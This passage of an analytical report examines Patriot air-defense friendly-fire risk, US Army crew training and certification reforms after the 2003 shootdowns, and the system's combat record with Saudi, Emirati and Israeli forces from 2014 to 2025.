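Some invented figures show the size of the problem. Take the 41,000 coalition sorties of 2003 and suppose that an enemy flew 20, none of which replied:

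| Equipment | Silent friendly sorties | Friendly share of all silent sorties |
|---|---|---|
| IFF that fails on 1 sortie in 200 | 205 | 91 percent |
| IFF that fails on 1 sortie in 2,000 | About 20 | About half |
| The better IFF, plus recognition that clears 9 in 10 of the silent friendly aircraft | About 2 | About 9 percent |

With the poorer IFF, an aircraft that does not reply is almost certainly friendly. With a tenfold improvement, it is about as likely to be friendly as hostile. The additional recognition check makes the lack of a reply a fairly strong sign of an enemy, but both checks still fail to identify about two friendly sorties. The last row also assumes that IFF and recognition fail independently. If jamming disrupted both, more friendly aircraft would go unidentified.

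Rare errors still cause incidents over enough flights, and they are hard to find in tests. If Patriot made a dangerous error on one sortie in 20,000, a trial with 272 sorties, like the one in 2013, would have only about a 1.4 percent chance of producing one. The Army would need roughly 60,000 sorties to have a 95 percent chance of seeing one.

No test program could include that many flights. As a partial substitute, DOT&E suggested in 2005 that Patriot be tested during large exercises with many types of aircraft, sensors and weapons, and it was still recommending this in 2017. Simulators can produce far more flights, but they reproduce only the faults that someone thought to include.

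## Crew training and certification, 2004 to 2026

A Patriot crew is the last safeguard when the software mislabels a friendly jet, and a crew that has practiced only with correct symbols may not notice a wrong one. The Army's board of inquiry into the 2003 shootdowns blamed training built on rote drills. The Army has since added incidents like those of 2003 to its training and taught operators to question the computer's classification. As of 2017, however, it had neither substantially lengthened training nor kept crews together longer. Pentagon testers found operators underprepared in four successive operational tests between 2006 and 2017.

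### The gunnery tables

Patriot soldiers learn the basics at an Army school and most of the job in their unit. There they work through twelve gunnery tables, which are numbered groups of tasks that become harder as the numbers rise. In a 2007 guide for unit trainers, Hawley and Mares described how one battalion, the 5th Battalion of the 7th Air Defense Artillery Regiment, organized the tables for air battle training:

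| Tables | Deadline after arrival in the unit | What the soldier learns | Simulated air battle to pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| I to IV (basic) | 90 days | Individual tasks, basic tactics, communications and what the system can do | Low intensity, level 5 |
| V to VIII (intermediate) | 180 days | Battalion and brigade tactics, as a member of a named crew | Medium intensity, level 11 |
| IX to XII (advanced) | 270 days | Advanced battalion and brigade tactics, still in a crew | High intensity, level 16 |

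The levels come from the Reticle Aim Level, the Army's scale of scenario difficulty. At each stage a soldier also had to pass every task for his or her position. All three deadlines ran from the day the soldier arrived, so each block took about three months. After Table XII, soldiers continued with refresher training, reading and tactical seminars for as long as they stayed, because air battle skills fade quickly without practice.

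Officially, new soldiers left the Army's Patriot operator course already certified at Table IV. Unit trainers generally doubted this, and they had the same doubts about new officers. The battalion's program took everyone through the basic tables again. Hawley and Mares thought this was worthwhile, especially for soldiers who had been out of school for more than a month.

### Certified but not qualified

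Table VIII was the entry standard for an operational crew. The experts the Army Research Laboratory interviewed after the shootdowns often called it a "learners permit." Hawley and Mares agreed, and called crews at this level novices. These crews had shown that they could fight an air battle in which objects were what they appeared to be, for example when a missile symbol represented an actual missile.

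Both shootdowns, which killed three airmen, began with a wrong symbol on the crew's display. Yet a crew could meet the Army's standard, Table VIII, without ever having practiced for that problem. According to Hawley and Mares, this was the "limited standard" that the board of inquiry had complained about. They urged commanders not to confuse certification, which records that a crew has passed, with qualification, which means it can do the job in combat.

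The Army counts certified crews when it judges whether a unit is ready, so commanders who were short a crew had a practical reason to want the next group of soldiers to pass. *Enhancing Fire Control Decision-Making with the Patriot Cognitive Skills Trainer* (Graves, Blankenbeckler and Stallings, 2017), a study for the Army Research Institute, reported that each battery needed at least two certified crews and might need a third to work eight-hour shifts.

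Hawley and Mares accepted that a battalion might need the 180-day and 270-day deadlines to report its status. They wanted training to continue at full intensity afterward, with the unit's own commanders and training managers checking the quality of instructors, scenarios and grading. They also warned evaluators against bending the standard.

### Routine and adaptive expertise

The proposed remedy had two stages. Crews would first develop routine expertise, the ability to perform reliably when little is ambiguous. They would then build adaptive expertise, the ability to recognize an unusual situation and work out how to respond.

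The proposal drew on the psychologist Gary Klein's account of how experts decide under time pressure. In his account, they recognize a pattern they have seen before, recall what worked, and quickly imagine whether it would work again, and they rarely list and weigh their options. By this reasoning, operators who have only seen missile symbols that correctly marked missiles will recognize a missile and fire. Having also seen jets mislabeled as missiles would give them a second pattern to compare with what is on the scope, and a reason to check the track's speed.

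Much of the advice for the routine stage was about running existing training properly. Trainers should write each scenario to force particular decisions and retire it after about three uses, because soldiers start to recognize it and play to win. They should grade the whole job as well as the separate tasks. Soldiers should train until they are competent, however long that takes, under instructors who have recently done the job. The review after each exercise should explain why an action was wrong.

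The adaptive stage would use confusing scenarios with unannounced surprises, as the Defense Science Board had recommended. Hawley and Mares thought it would be a mistake simply to copy the events of 2003 into the simulator, because crews might take those few examples for a complete list, and the next war would produce different ones. Scenarios had to vary and keep getting harder, and crews needed what psychologists call deliberate practice, meaning many hours of relevant practice with immediate feedback from an expert. If a crew shot down a simulated airliner, for example, an instructor would immediately show them which clue they had missed and then give them a different problem that depended on a similar clue.

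They also wanted to borrow crew resource management from aviation. This training teaches a crew to share information, divide up work and watch for one another's mistakes. Army-sponsored research on aircrews had found that it improved performance about as much as keeping the same people flying together, which made it attractive to a branch that could not keep its crews together. But in the Patriot simulator experiment with 28 two-person teams, communication training had not helped. The aviation courses may have been better or longer, but their success is only a moderate reason to expect the same in a Patriot van.

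### How long an operator needs

Hawley and Mares thought 270 days was too short, based partly on comparisons in *Training for Effective Human Supervisory Control of Air and Missile Defense* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2006). An Israeli tactical control officer, who leads the crew in a Patriot battery's van, needed at least 31 months of training and unit experience for full certification. A US air traffic controller handling aircraft between airports needed 28 to 40 months, made up of four months at an academy and two to three years of apprenticeship.

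Both figures fit cognitive scientist Donald Norman's rule that a novice needs at least 5,000 hours of practice to become an entry-level expert in any complex activity. Norman equated this with two years of full-time work at about 48 hours a week. All relevant training, including time at school, counts toward the total.

By that measure, a US operator was well short. The Army's course for Patriot operators lasted 20 weeks when Graves and colleagues described it, and 270 days is about 39 weeks. Even if the soldier had spent all 48 hours of every week practicing, the total would have been:

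- (20 + 39) × 48 ≈ 2,800 hours

That is a little more than half of Norman's minimum, and the real figure must have been much lower, because soldiers also maintain equipment, stand guard and go on leave.

The 5,000 hours are a rule of thumb that was not derived from Patriot crews. Hawley and Mares also stressed that good practice teaches more per hour than bad practice. The comparisons show how long two organizations trained people, but not how many mistakes those people later made. Part of the gap may exist because an Israeli officer gains unit experience before full certification, while an American gains much of it afterward. Ukrainian crews later went into combat after a US course of only weeks. The firmest conclusion is that the US Army put crews on operational duty unusually early and so depended heavily on what they learned later.

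### The demonstration project

Hawley's team had a chance to try its ideas with the Army's Air Defense School. Hawley wrote in Armed Forces Journal in 2011 that Patriot units trained mainly on their own equipment, which has a built-in simulation. A separate facility could connect a unit to all the other command posts involved in a real engagement, but staff there often found that arriving crews needed extensive remedial training before they could use it. Training was weakest in the middle stage, where crews were meant to progress from basic drills to complex battles.

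To fill that gap, the team and the school built a course centered on deliberate practice, with stand-alone training equipment, new lessons and expert soldiers as instructors. Participants came from an operational Patriot unit. The project aimed to show what such training would look like, how well it would work and how soldiers would receive it, and Hawley reported positive results on all three. The results are encouraging but weak evidence, because he did not report the number of participants, their scores or a comparison group, and his team was evaluating its own proposal.

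Units could then acquire stand-alone trainers to supplement the simulation in their own vans, but the air defense branch did little to follow up on deliberate practice, which Hawley's team considered the most important part of the reform. The demonstration had combined the equipment with expert instructors and a new teaching method, so its success does not show that the equipment would help without them. Hawley wrote that decades of military research had often found that the design of instruction mattered more than the realism of the simulator.

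### Training in the mid-2010s

Graves and colleagues give the most detailed public account of what had changed a decade after the shootdowns. In a project from 2014 to 2016, they interviewed 25 trainers and leaders at the Air Defense School and 30 more in operational units and their headquarters, and watched two battalions prepare for missions overseas.

The training framework was much the same when the study came out. Crews still followed the Army's 2008 gunnery manual for Patriot brigades. They worked through Tables I to XII and needed the intermediate certification, Table VIII, for a real mission. But the Army had strong courses for its specialists. The ten-week Patriot Master Gunner Course prepared sergeants to design and run gunnery training for their units, and only 72 percent of students graduated. The six-week Top Gun Course taught selected officers and warrant officers to plan missile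 defenses and advise commanders.

Before a battalion deployed, a team from the 32nd Army Air and Missile Defense Command, rather than the battalion itself, tested its crews. Crews fought three or four simulated battles a day, each lasting 20 to 45 minutes, and reviewed each one afterward. The team based the battles on the enemy forces, rules of engagement and command arrangements at the battalion's destination. Its simulator operators could add unexpected events during a battle, sometimes in response to what they had just heard a crew say over the radio. The process could take two weeks.

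This was much closer to what the reviews had asked for than the training of 2003, but Graves and colleagues found that most of it still exercised procedures. Crews faced a situation that required a real decision, beyond putting tasks in order, only once or twice a day. When a crew did badly, the team often repeated the same scenario or a close variation, so the crew learned the right steps but not necessarily why they were right. Strict rules of engagement for some missions also reduced practice in making decisions, because crews had to request approval where they might otherwise have decided for themselves.

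Short, intense simulated battles also cannot reproduce the long hours of boredom that worried General Vane. Crews in a simulator know an attack is coming and have good reason to expect most missile symbols to be real, whereas crews in Iraq waited for days and saw hundreds of false missiles. Training for a mass attack is necessary, but it may strengthen the habit of firing early unless the scenarios also include long quiet periods and many friendly aircraft.

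The least experienced people often held the most important crew positions. Either a lieutenant or a warrant officer could lead the crew in the van, but the researchers saw only lieutenants doing it. Warrant officers had been experienced sergeants before they took a 35-week course on Patriot, while new lieutenants took a course of about 18 weeks, only a fraction of which dealt with Patriot. In one unit, a private routinely worked at the second console. Soldiers usually trained new arrivals on top of their regular jobs, often with little preparation. Some of these trainers were Master Gunner graduates, but one was a junior specialist with a talent for teaching.

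### The Patriot Cognitive Skills Trainer

Graves and colleagues built a computer program to give new operators more practice at making decisions. They asked 26 experienced Patriot soldiers and civilian trainers which situations demand real thought, and identified nine kinds. One was correcting a wrong classification, for example when an aircraft's speed did not match its symbol. Others included a mass attack by different kinds of missile and an order to fire at an enemy aircraft whose track had merged with a friendly one.

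The program has five scenarios of increasing difficulty, set in a fictional war in the southeastern United States so that nothing in it is secret. A soldier sees a series of still pictures of a radar scope, along with information about the mission, the enemy, the terrain, the unit's equipment and the time available. The soldier chooses what to do, often by ranking three actions, and picks the facts that mattered most. The program then compares the answers with those a panel of senior Patriot experts agreed on.

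For ranked answers, the program takes the difference between the soldier's rank and the experts' rank for each option, squares it and adds up the results. An option left unranked counts as fourth. Suppose that there are five options and the soldier agrees with the experts' first two choices, but replaces their third choice with an option they left out. Two options are then one place off:

- (4 − 3)² + (3 − 4)² = 2

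The worst possible score in this example is 26, so the soldier's score is about 8 percent of the way from full agreement with the experts to complete disagreement. The program rates anything under 20 percent as similar to the experts.

Sixteen enlisted Patriot operators and four warrant officers from the 108th Air Defense Artillery Brigade at Fort Bragg, North Carolina, tried the scenarios. No lieutenants took part, although they usually lead the crews. The 20 soldiers spent an average of two hours and 13 minutes on the scenarios, and their average scores fell from 76 percent on the easiest to between 42 and 53 percent on the three hardest.

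Afterward they rated their own skills in 11 areas from 0 to 7, both as they had been before the training and as they were now. All 11 averages rose, six of them by a statistically significant amount. The significant gains were mostly in setting priorities and anticipating what the enemy would do. The average for dealing with wrongly classified tracks, the skill most relevant to the 2003 shootdowns, rose from 3.7 to 4.3, just short of significance.

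Soldiers found the program hard and thought it useful, but the results do not show that it made them better at the job, because there was no control group, no before-and-after test of performance, and no follow-up in a real van. The soldiers also did not have to decide quickly, although lack of time was a large part of the problem in 2003.

The experts' answers were also a questionable standard. Panel members had to discuss them to reach a consensus, and some soldiers disputed it, partly because their batteries had different procedures. Graves and colleagues thought such arguments could be valuable if an instructor led them, and recommended the program as a supplement to other training. They gave copies to the school, the 32nd Command's evaluation team and the brigade, but did not report that any unit required it.

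### What the Army adopted

By 2017, the Army had accepted several of the proposals made after the shootdowns and left the most expensive ones undone:

| Proposal | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Put incidents like those of 2003 into training | Adopted by 2017 |
| Teach operators to query the system's classification and identification | Adopted by 2017 |
| Give units stand-alone trainers | Available by 2011 |
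| Rebuild training around deliberate practice | Demonstrated, with little follow-up |
| Lengthen courses and unit training | No substantial increase by 2017 |
| Keep crews in their jobs long enough to become proficient | Not achieved by 2017 |

Hawley thought the most important change was that the Army now accepted that the system is sometimes wrong. Teaching crews how to check a classification responds directly to both shootdowns and requires few resources. It also makes a pause for the operator's consent more useful, because the crew knows how to use the time to check the classification.

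Besides Hawley, the answers of the 20 soldiers at Fort Bragg suggest that training had improved. Fourteen said that their Patriot training had often or always required them to analyze information to deal with wrongly classified tracks, and 16 said they had learned methods for solving engagement problems. These answers are hard to reconcile with what Graves and colleagues saw elsewhere. The brigade may have trained its soldiers unusually well, or the soldiers may have counted drills as problem solving. The researchers could not tell which, because they did not watch the brigade's training.

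Hawley had reason to doubt that the changes went far enough. He wrote that incidents like those of 2003 still occurred in operational tests of new Patriot software, particularly when events departed from the script and operators faced something they had not seen or trained for. In 2007, he and Mares had predicted that crews would have this weakness if the Army merely added the old surprises to its scenarios. A crew that has learned to recognize a returning jet that looks like an anti-radiation missile may still not know what to do when a drone or an airliner produces some other misleading picture.

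Hawley also became less sure that training could solve the problem. In 2007 he and Mares argued that enough good practice would produce crews able to supervise the system. Ten years later he wrote that he no longer knew what "adequately trained" meant for people who watch a nearly autonomous weapon, because people are so poor at staying alert for rare events and then stepping in. If he is right, even a 31-month course would leave some of the risk. That is a reason to improve the software and tighten control of fire as well as train better crews, and it does not excuse training crews below the standard they could reach.

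### Deployments and turnover

The Army has had trouble giving Patriot crews more time to train because commanders around the world want more batteries than it can easily supply. In 2016, Army officials told GAO that Patriot units deployed so often that the training schedule did not prepare operators for all their tasks before they left. The Army responded by changing the order of certification so that crews finished the high-priority training first and did the rest after deploying. Whether this sensible change made friendly fire less likely depends on whether the Army counted practice with ambiguous tracks as high priority, and GAO's report does not list the tasks.

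The Army also planned to shorten most Patriot deployments from 12 months to nine, partly to leave time at home for training and new equipment. Five battalions would remain on 12-month tours over the following five years. The new equipment would take up some of the time at home, because for several years the Army would have to train soldiers on PDB-7, PDB-8 and the new IBCS network at once.

Turnover undid some of what crews learned. Hawley wrote in 2011 that Patriot units were very turbulent. Part of this came from the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, but much of it came from the Army's normal way of moving people between jobs. A brigade could also transfer soldiers between battalions to fill gaps. Of the 20 soldiers in the Fort Bragg program, 11 had been in their current assignment for six months or less. The program was designed for newer operators, so the group may not be typical.

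If each of the three people in a van stayed in the job for two years, an invented figure, and they left at evenly spaced times, someone would leave every eight months. Under the 5th Battalion's program, a new arrival had nine months to reach Table XII, so the crew might lose another member before the newest one had finished. If Norman's rule is roughly right, each operator would also leave at about the time he or she became an entry-level expert.

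Longer courses alone would not solve this. If the Army added a year of school without extending the total assignment, operators would be better prepared but would serve for less time, and the Army would need more of them to staff the same vans. Keeping operators at the consoles longer would be more efficient, but it would require changes to how the Army promotes and moves soldiers, which the air defense branch cannot make alone.

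### The testers' findings and the plans for 2025

DOT&E's opinion of operator training barely changed over four software releases. After the PDB-6 and PDB-6.5 tests, it found that operators were not trained well enough to meet Patriot's demands. In its report for 2014, according to Defence24's *The US Patriot in trouble again*, it asked the Army to prepare operators for modern combat. Its report for 2015, *Patriot Advanced Capability-3 (PAC-3)*, still listed inadequate training among the problems from the PDB-7 test. After the PDB-8 test, which ended in 2017, DOT&E found that training had again failed to prepare operators for complex engagements. The following year it called the training shortfalls long-standing.

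Four similar findings in a row in the public reports show that the Army kept fielding versions of Patriot that its standard training did not fully prepare soldiers to use. Training could have improved over that time and still fallen behind, because each release gave operators more to do. The reports include no scores for comparing the crews of 2006 with those of 2017.

GAO reported that soldiers who had to both operate and maintain the equipment performed poorly in the PDB-7 test because they had so many complex tasks. The Army planned to separate the two roles as it moved Patriot to IBCS. It also planned to add more advanced levels of certification, covering skills that the existing process left out, and to put more emphasis on working with other forces. Officials expected to finish these changes and the conversion to IBCS by 2025.

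IBCS fell well behind that schedule, so the training changes tied to it may have been delayed too. DOT&E's 2018 finding is too old to describe the crews of 2026, most of whom will have arrived since then. Under the plan, operators would no longer have to repair the equipment, which would give them more time to practice air battles. But the Army also wanted them to run several kinds of air defense system instead of only Patriot, so they would have less time to learn the errors each system is prone to unless they stayed at the consoles longer than their predecessors did.

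## Saudi Arabia and Israel, 2014 to 2025

Saudi, Emirati and Israeli crews fired Patriot in combat many times between 2014 and 2025. They fought under their own governments' rules of engagement, and the US Army's changes to training and certification did not apply to them. Their record is therefore better evidence about the equipment and how armies generally use it than about the American reforms. Neither Saudi Arabia nor Israel has confirmed that one of its Patriots hit a friendly aircraft. But the Saudi-led coalition in Yemen probably shot down one of its own helicopters and one of its own drones, and it may have used Patriot against the drone. Israeli crews reportedly launched interceptors because of false identifications.

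### What equipment and training they had

Williams and Shaikh (2020), in *The Missile War in Yemen*, a study for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, count six Saudi Patriot battalions. These mostly fired the GEM/T, a version of the PAC-2 improved for use against ballistic missiles, and began receiving PAC-3s in 2017. The United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia's main partner in Yemen, had up to three battalions equipped for the PAC-3. Israel also used the GEM/T, reportedly in eight batteries, according to The War Zone's *Could Ukraine Get Israel’s Mothballed Patriot Air Defense Batteries?*

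The risk to friendly aircraft depends more on the classification software than on the type of missile. None of the three governments has said publicly which software release its batteries used. Israel upgraded its Patriots in 2012, according to Breaking Defense's *Israel retires Patriot air defenses as native air defense systems step up* (2024), while Globes' *Israel replaces Patriot with David's Sling* reports that Israel refrained from upgrading them. Both can be true if Israel made no further upgrades after 2012, in which case its crews never had the improvements in PDB-7 and PDB-8.

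There is just as little evidence of American training. The Washington Institute's *Plugging the Gaps in Saudi Arabia's Air Defenses* says the United States probably helped the Saudi units facing Yemen become good at stopping low-flying attacks. In Israel, soldiers of the US Army's 10th Army Air and Missile Defense Command attended a Patriot live-fire exercise in March 2018. Neither shows that Saudi or Israeli crews learned to question the computer's classification, which the US Army was teaching its own operators to do by 2017.

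### Saudi Arabia's defense against Houthi missiles

In March 2015 a Saudi-led coalition began bombing the Houthis, an Iranian-backed movement that had seized Yemen's capital. The Houthis had captured much of the Yemeni army's missile stock, and on 6 June the coalition reported intercepting a Scud aimed at a Saudi air base near Khamis Mushait. By April 2020 the coalition had reported more than 162 intercepts of ballistic missiles. Williams and Shaikh call this the heaviest use of missile defense in any conflict up to then.

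Counts of intercepts vary by source. Raytheon, which makes Patriot, said in July 2016 that Saudi Patriots had a "100 percent success rate," and in November 2017 that they had made over 100 successful engagements. A United Nations panel listed 55 confirmed or reported intercepts for 2015 through 2017, and CSIS listed 57. Williams and Shaikh note that these figures don't necessarily conflict, since many engagements probably went unreported. They also found that both the coalition and the Houthis had made false claims, and they thought the data too incomplete to calculate a success rate.

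The attacks on Riyadh received the most outside scrutiny:

| Date | Saudi or coalition claim | What outsiders found |
|---|---|---|
| 19 May 2017 | Intercepted | The UN disputed this; the missile came down 68 km from Riyadh |
| 4 November 2017 | Intercepted | Patriot probably hit the spent booster and missed the warhead |
| 19 December 2017 | Intercepted | The UN neither verified nor disputed this |
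| 25 March 2018 | All seven missiles intercepted | Lewis found no evidence of any intercept |
| 24 June 2018 | Two missiles intercepted | The UN verified this |

The missile of 4 November was a Burkan-2H, whose warhead separates from its booster in flight. Patriot's radar then detects at least two objects, and the system must distinguish the warhead from the rest. Saudi crews fired at least four interceptors. Jeffrey Lewis, an arms control researcher, led a team that studied photographs and videos of the debris. According to The Times of Israel's *US Patriot missiles may have failed in Saudi Arabia*, the evidence suggested that the interceptors missed or hit only the missile's back end. The warhead exploded in an empty area near the main terminal of Riyadh's airport.

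Lewis (2018), in *Patriot Missiles Are Made in America and Fail Everywhere*, went further after the attack of March 2018, calling Patriot "a lemon of a missile defense system." That claim goes beyond the evidence. AGSIW, a Washington institute that studies the Gulf states, cautioned that judging whether an intercept succeeded usually requires radar data as well as video and debris, and that metal falling on a city does not prove a miss. Successful intercepts also produce falling wreckage. Defense One's *Did the Saudis Shoot Down a Houthi Missile on Nov. 4?* (2017) argued that one doubtful case should not outweigh dozens of successes, but that argument depends on how many of those successes were real.

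Williams and Shaikh offer better evidence that the defenses helped. At least four of the seven deadliest Houthi missile strikes probably hit places with no missile defense at the time. In September 2015, for example, a missile killed 60 coalition soldiers at a base in Marib, Yemen, and the Emirates responded by moving Patriots into the country.

Even a perfect record against missiles would not prove that crews could avoid firing at friendly aircraft, as the war in Iraq had shown. The Saudi campaign is more useful as a test of how crews behaved over a long war in which missiles were fairly rare. The coalition reported 162 intercepts over about 62 months, or fewer than three a month across every battery in Saudi Arabia and Yemen. Crews in Iraq had nine missiles to engage in one month. Most Saudi crews must have spent nearly all their time watching friendly traffic with no missile incoming,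 which is when a false missile symbol is most dangerous.

Drones made it harder for Patriot crews to identify what was in the air. Emirati officers cited in a 2017 report said the Houthis flew some drones into Patriot radars to blind a battery before firing missiles at the area it defended. A small drone is difficult to tell from radar clutter, and it can come from any direction, while a Patriot radar covers only one sector. A crew worried about such attacks has a reason to fire at small, slow, unidentified objects, but these could be the coalition's own drones.

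### Coalition aircraft lost to friendly fire

Coalition aircraft flew near friendly Patriots. The opening air campaign alone included over 2,000 sorties, and reported intercepts indicate that Patriots were around Khamis Mushait, Jizan and Najran, all close to the border the aircraft were crossing.

On 18 April 2017 a Saudi Black Hawk helicopter crashed in Marib province, killing 12 soldiers. In Oman Observer's *‘Friendly fire’ downed Saudi helicopter in Yemen* (2017), a senior Yemeni officer said the air defense system "was triggered automatically" because the ground operations center had not identified the helicopter. Another Yemeni officer blamed a technical error that produced an incorrect reading. The coalition neither confirmed nor denied friendly fire, and nobody quoted in the article named the weapon.

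This sounds much like Patriot's automatic mode, and the Emirates had stationed Patriots in Marib, but other air defense weapons also have automatic modes. The user-submitted Aviation Safety Network entry *Accident Sikorsky UH-60L Black Hawk, Tuesday 18 April 2017* (2017) attributes the loss to a Pantsir-S1, a Russian-made short-range system. The entry is weak evidence, but it is the only published attribution to a particular weapon, and a short-range system is more likely than a Patriot to engage a low-flying helicopter near its landing site. The crash is good evidence that coalition air defenses could mistake a friendly aircraft for an enemy, but it should not be counted as a Patriot incident.

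The other case has a stronger link to Patriot, but the facts are even less clear. In April 2019 the coalition announced that it had shot down a Houthi drone heading for Asir, in southwestern Saudi Arabia. Defence Blog, a trade site, reported that debris photographed at Seiyun, in Yemen, came from a CH-4B, a Chinese-made armed drone that the Saudi air force flew. It added that some sources said a Patriot had hit the drone. *ASN Wikibase Occurrence # 223898* (2019), a user-submitted entry on the Aviation Safety Network, also names Patriot and says the crew mistook the drone for an Iranian design used by the Houthis. However, Seiyun is hundreds of kilometers east of Asir, so these reports may have combined two events, one involving a Houthi drone and the other a Saudi one.

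If a Patriot did destroy the CH-4B, nobody died, but the error resembles the one that the rules for aircraft are meant to prevent. The crew would have correctly identified the object as a drone but been wrong about whose it was. A reply to an IFF query, or a call to whoever was flying Saudi drones that night, might have prevented the mistake, whereas better missile classification would not have.

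Several other coalition aircraft crashed without a convincing public explanation, including a Bahraini F-16 in Jizan in 2015 and a Jordanian F-16 in Najran in 2017. Williams and Shaikh suspect that Houthi fire may have caused some of the losses that the coalition blamed on mechanical or human error. No published evidence connects Patriot with any of these crashes. But the coalition published no inquiry like Britain's into the loss of its Tornado, and it sometimes claimed intercepts that had not happened, so a friendly-fire shootdown could have stayed secret.

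Even a complete and honest record would be hard to interpret without knowing how many friendly flights passed within a Patriot battery's view. Suppose that the Saudi and Emirati batteries were no safer than the American ones in Iraq, at two shootdowns in about 41,000 sorties:

- With 10,000 friendly sorties in view, the expected number of shootdowns is about 0.5, and there is a 61 percent chance of none at all.
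- With 100,000 sorties in view, the expected number is about five, and the chance of none is below 1 percent.

A clean record would be strong evidence that the coalition's batteries were safer than the American ones of 2003 if it covered 100,000 sorties, but almost no evidence if it covered 10,000. The number of sorties is not public. A lower friendly-fire rate also would not show why the batteries were safer, since the coalition might have had better software, tighter control of fire or fewer aircraft returning over its batteries with broken transponders.

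### Why nobody stopped the Abqaiq attack

On 14 September 2019, drones and cruise missiles hit the oil processing plant at Abqaiq and the oilfield at Khurais, in eastern Saudi Arabia, and temporarily cut the country's oil production by more than half. CSIS reports that, by the Saudi count, 18 drones struck Abqaiq. The Houthis claimed responsibility, but the United States and Saudi Arabia blamed Iran. Abqaiq had a Patriot battery, short-range missiles and guns, but none of them stopped the attack.

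In explaining the failure, the Washington Institute emphasizes that Saudi defenses were overstretched and badly coordinated. The war in Yemen had pulled many of them to the southwest, and most of those left around the oil plants faced east, toward Iran, but the weapons came from the north, near the borders with Iraq and Kuwait. US officials quoted in *U.S., Saudi Military Forces Failed to Detect Attack on Oil Facilities* also said that attention had been on Yemen and that the weapons seemed to have flown too low for radar to detect.

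Low flight shortens the warning even for a radar that is switched on and pointing the right way, because the earth's curvature hides the weapon until it is close. A standard approximation gives the distance in kilometers at which a radar can first see a target as 4.12 times the sum of the square roots of their heights in meters. With a radar antenna 5 meters above flat ground and a cruise missile flying at 50 meters, both assumed figures, the result is:

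- 4.12 × (√5 + √50) ≈ 38 km

A missile flying at 800 km/h covers that distance in just under three minutes, which agrees with the Washington Institute's estimate of two to three minutes between detection and impact. A drone at 200 km/h would take more than 11 minutes, but the radar might not detect it until much later because its echo is small.

Saudi crews on the Yemeni front had learned to use human spotters to point their radars at small targets, according to the Washington Institute, but the northern defenses failed to act on local reports and social media posts that hinted at an attack. Training may have contributed to this failure.

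Alternatively, the Patriot radar at Abqaiq may have been off. *Did Saudi Arabia Know an Attack was Coming?* analyzes public images from Europe's Sentinel-1 satellites, which use the same frequency band as the older Patriot radar. When the radar is transmitting, it leaves streaks of interference in the images. These show interference at Abqaiq only three times between 2017 and the attack, and none in the three months before it. A Patriot radar farther north, at the Saffaniyah oil plant, apparently came on five days before the attack and stayed on until a week after it.

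The satellites pass over only about every five days, so the method could miss a radar that ran briefly in between. The analysis also suggests that the Saudis had been warned of an attack and guarded the wrong plant, which is a lot to infer from one radar coming on. But the finding about Abqaiq is plausible, and it would make the other explanations partly redundant, because a Patriot crew with its radar off could not have engaged a drone from any direction or at any height. The explanations also fit together fairly well, since commanders who expected trouble from Yemen had less reason to keep a crew and a radar running around the clock at a plant far from the border.

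None of these accounts describes a Patriot crew seeing the attackers and holding fire for fear of hitting a friendly aircraft. The Washington Institute mentions misidentification only as a risk if the Saudis had used their older guns and short-range Shahine missiles over built-up areas or civilian airspace. Without evidence that a Patriot crew tracked the attackers and hesitated, Abqaiq cannot be used as an example of too much caution. Adding or removing a consent button would have made no difference to a battery that had not detected anything.

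### Israel's engagements of drones and jets

The first Patriots reached Israel during the 1991 Gulf War, but Israeli crews made their first intercept only in 2014, against a drone from Gaza. That year they destroyed two Hamas drones, two Syrian drones and a Syrian Su-24 bomber, according to CSIS's *Patriot*. In 2016 they fired at a small drone from Syria and missed, and air-to-air missiles from Israeli aircraft also missed it. They shot down another Syrian drone near the Golan Heights in November 2017.

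Israel's Patriot crews were busier in the summer of 2018 because the Syrian army was retaking territory close to the border. Israel fired a Patriot at a drone on 26 June. CSIS's *Israel Intercepts Syrian UAV with Patriot* (2018) reports that on 11 July Israel shot down a drone over the Sea of Galilee after it had come through Jordan and flown 10 km into Israel. Two days later Israel hit another over the demilitarized zone between Israel and Syria. The drone on 11 July may have flown so far because the Israelis took time to identify it, but they may equally have detected it late or waited for a safe place to bring it down.

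On 24 July 2018 Israel fired two Patriots at a Syrian jet and destroyed it. According to the military's own account, IDF (2018), Israeli forces identified the jet by tracking it from its takeoff at the T-4 air base in Syria as it flew toward Israel at high speed. The account says that they had sent warnings all day in several languages, including through the United Nations, and that the jet then flew about a mile into Israeli-controlled airspace. Syria said Israel had attacked the plane in Syrian airspace, according to DW's *Israel shoots down Syrian fighter jet 'in Israeli airspace'* (2018).

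The Israelis were more certain of who operated the jet than of its model. They first identified it only as a Sukhoi, then as either an Su-22 or an Su-24 in their published statement. Russia was also flying Sukhois in Syria, so the model would not have established who operated the jet. Its track back to a particular airfield was much better evidence. The Patriot crew in the Tornado shootdown had almost no such track history.

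The Israeli statement does not name the officer who approved the shot, but the order probably came from someone well above the battery. Patriot belonged to the Air Force's Air Defense Array, as The Jerusalem Post reported when one of the array's two known Patriot battalions closed, and commanders who had been issuing warnings all day were presumably also following the jet. US doctrine would normally require approval from a similar level before firing on an aircraft, so the case doesn't show that Israeli rules were stricter.

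Israeli crews seem to have made more mistakes after the war with Hamas began in October 2023. DefenseMirror's *Israel to Decommission Patriot Missile Systems due to Disuse* (2024) reports that false identifications had prompted interceptor launches during the war, and that the military used Patriot sparingly as a result. The report is secondhand and does not specify what the crews thought they were firing at. The commander of Israel's last Patriot battalion was more positive, telling Israel National News that his crews had intercepted 19 targets since 2014, nine of them during the war.

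Both statements could be accurate, because a count of intercepts leaves out launches at targets that did not exist. There is no published report that any of the mistaken launches endangered an Israeli aircraft. They are still the part of the Israeli record most relevant to the problems of 2003, because they suggest that crews in a tense war again fired because of wrong information from their screens or command posts.

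### Whether training and a single command explain the record

Israel's training and command structure probably reduced the risk of friendly fire. The officers who led its Patriot crews took 31 months to become fully certified. The Israeli Air Force ran the Patriots as well as the fighters, so the people approving a shot, unlike the US Army crews in Iraq, had good access to the flight plans of friendly aircraft.

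Israel's geography and its other weapons probably also helped. Patriot crews defended a small, familiar country where the same bases launched aircraft every day. They rarely had to engage ballistic missiles, because Israel had built Arrow and David's Sling for that. When Iran attacked in April 2024 with 110 ballistic missiles, 185 drones and 36 cruise missiles, Israel relied mainly on Arrow and David's Sling, according to Globes. Most of the known Patriot targets before the war were drones and jets, which leave more time for identification than missiles do, and the crews had little need for automatic mode.

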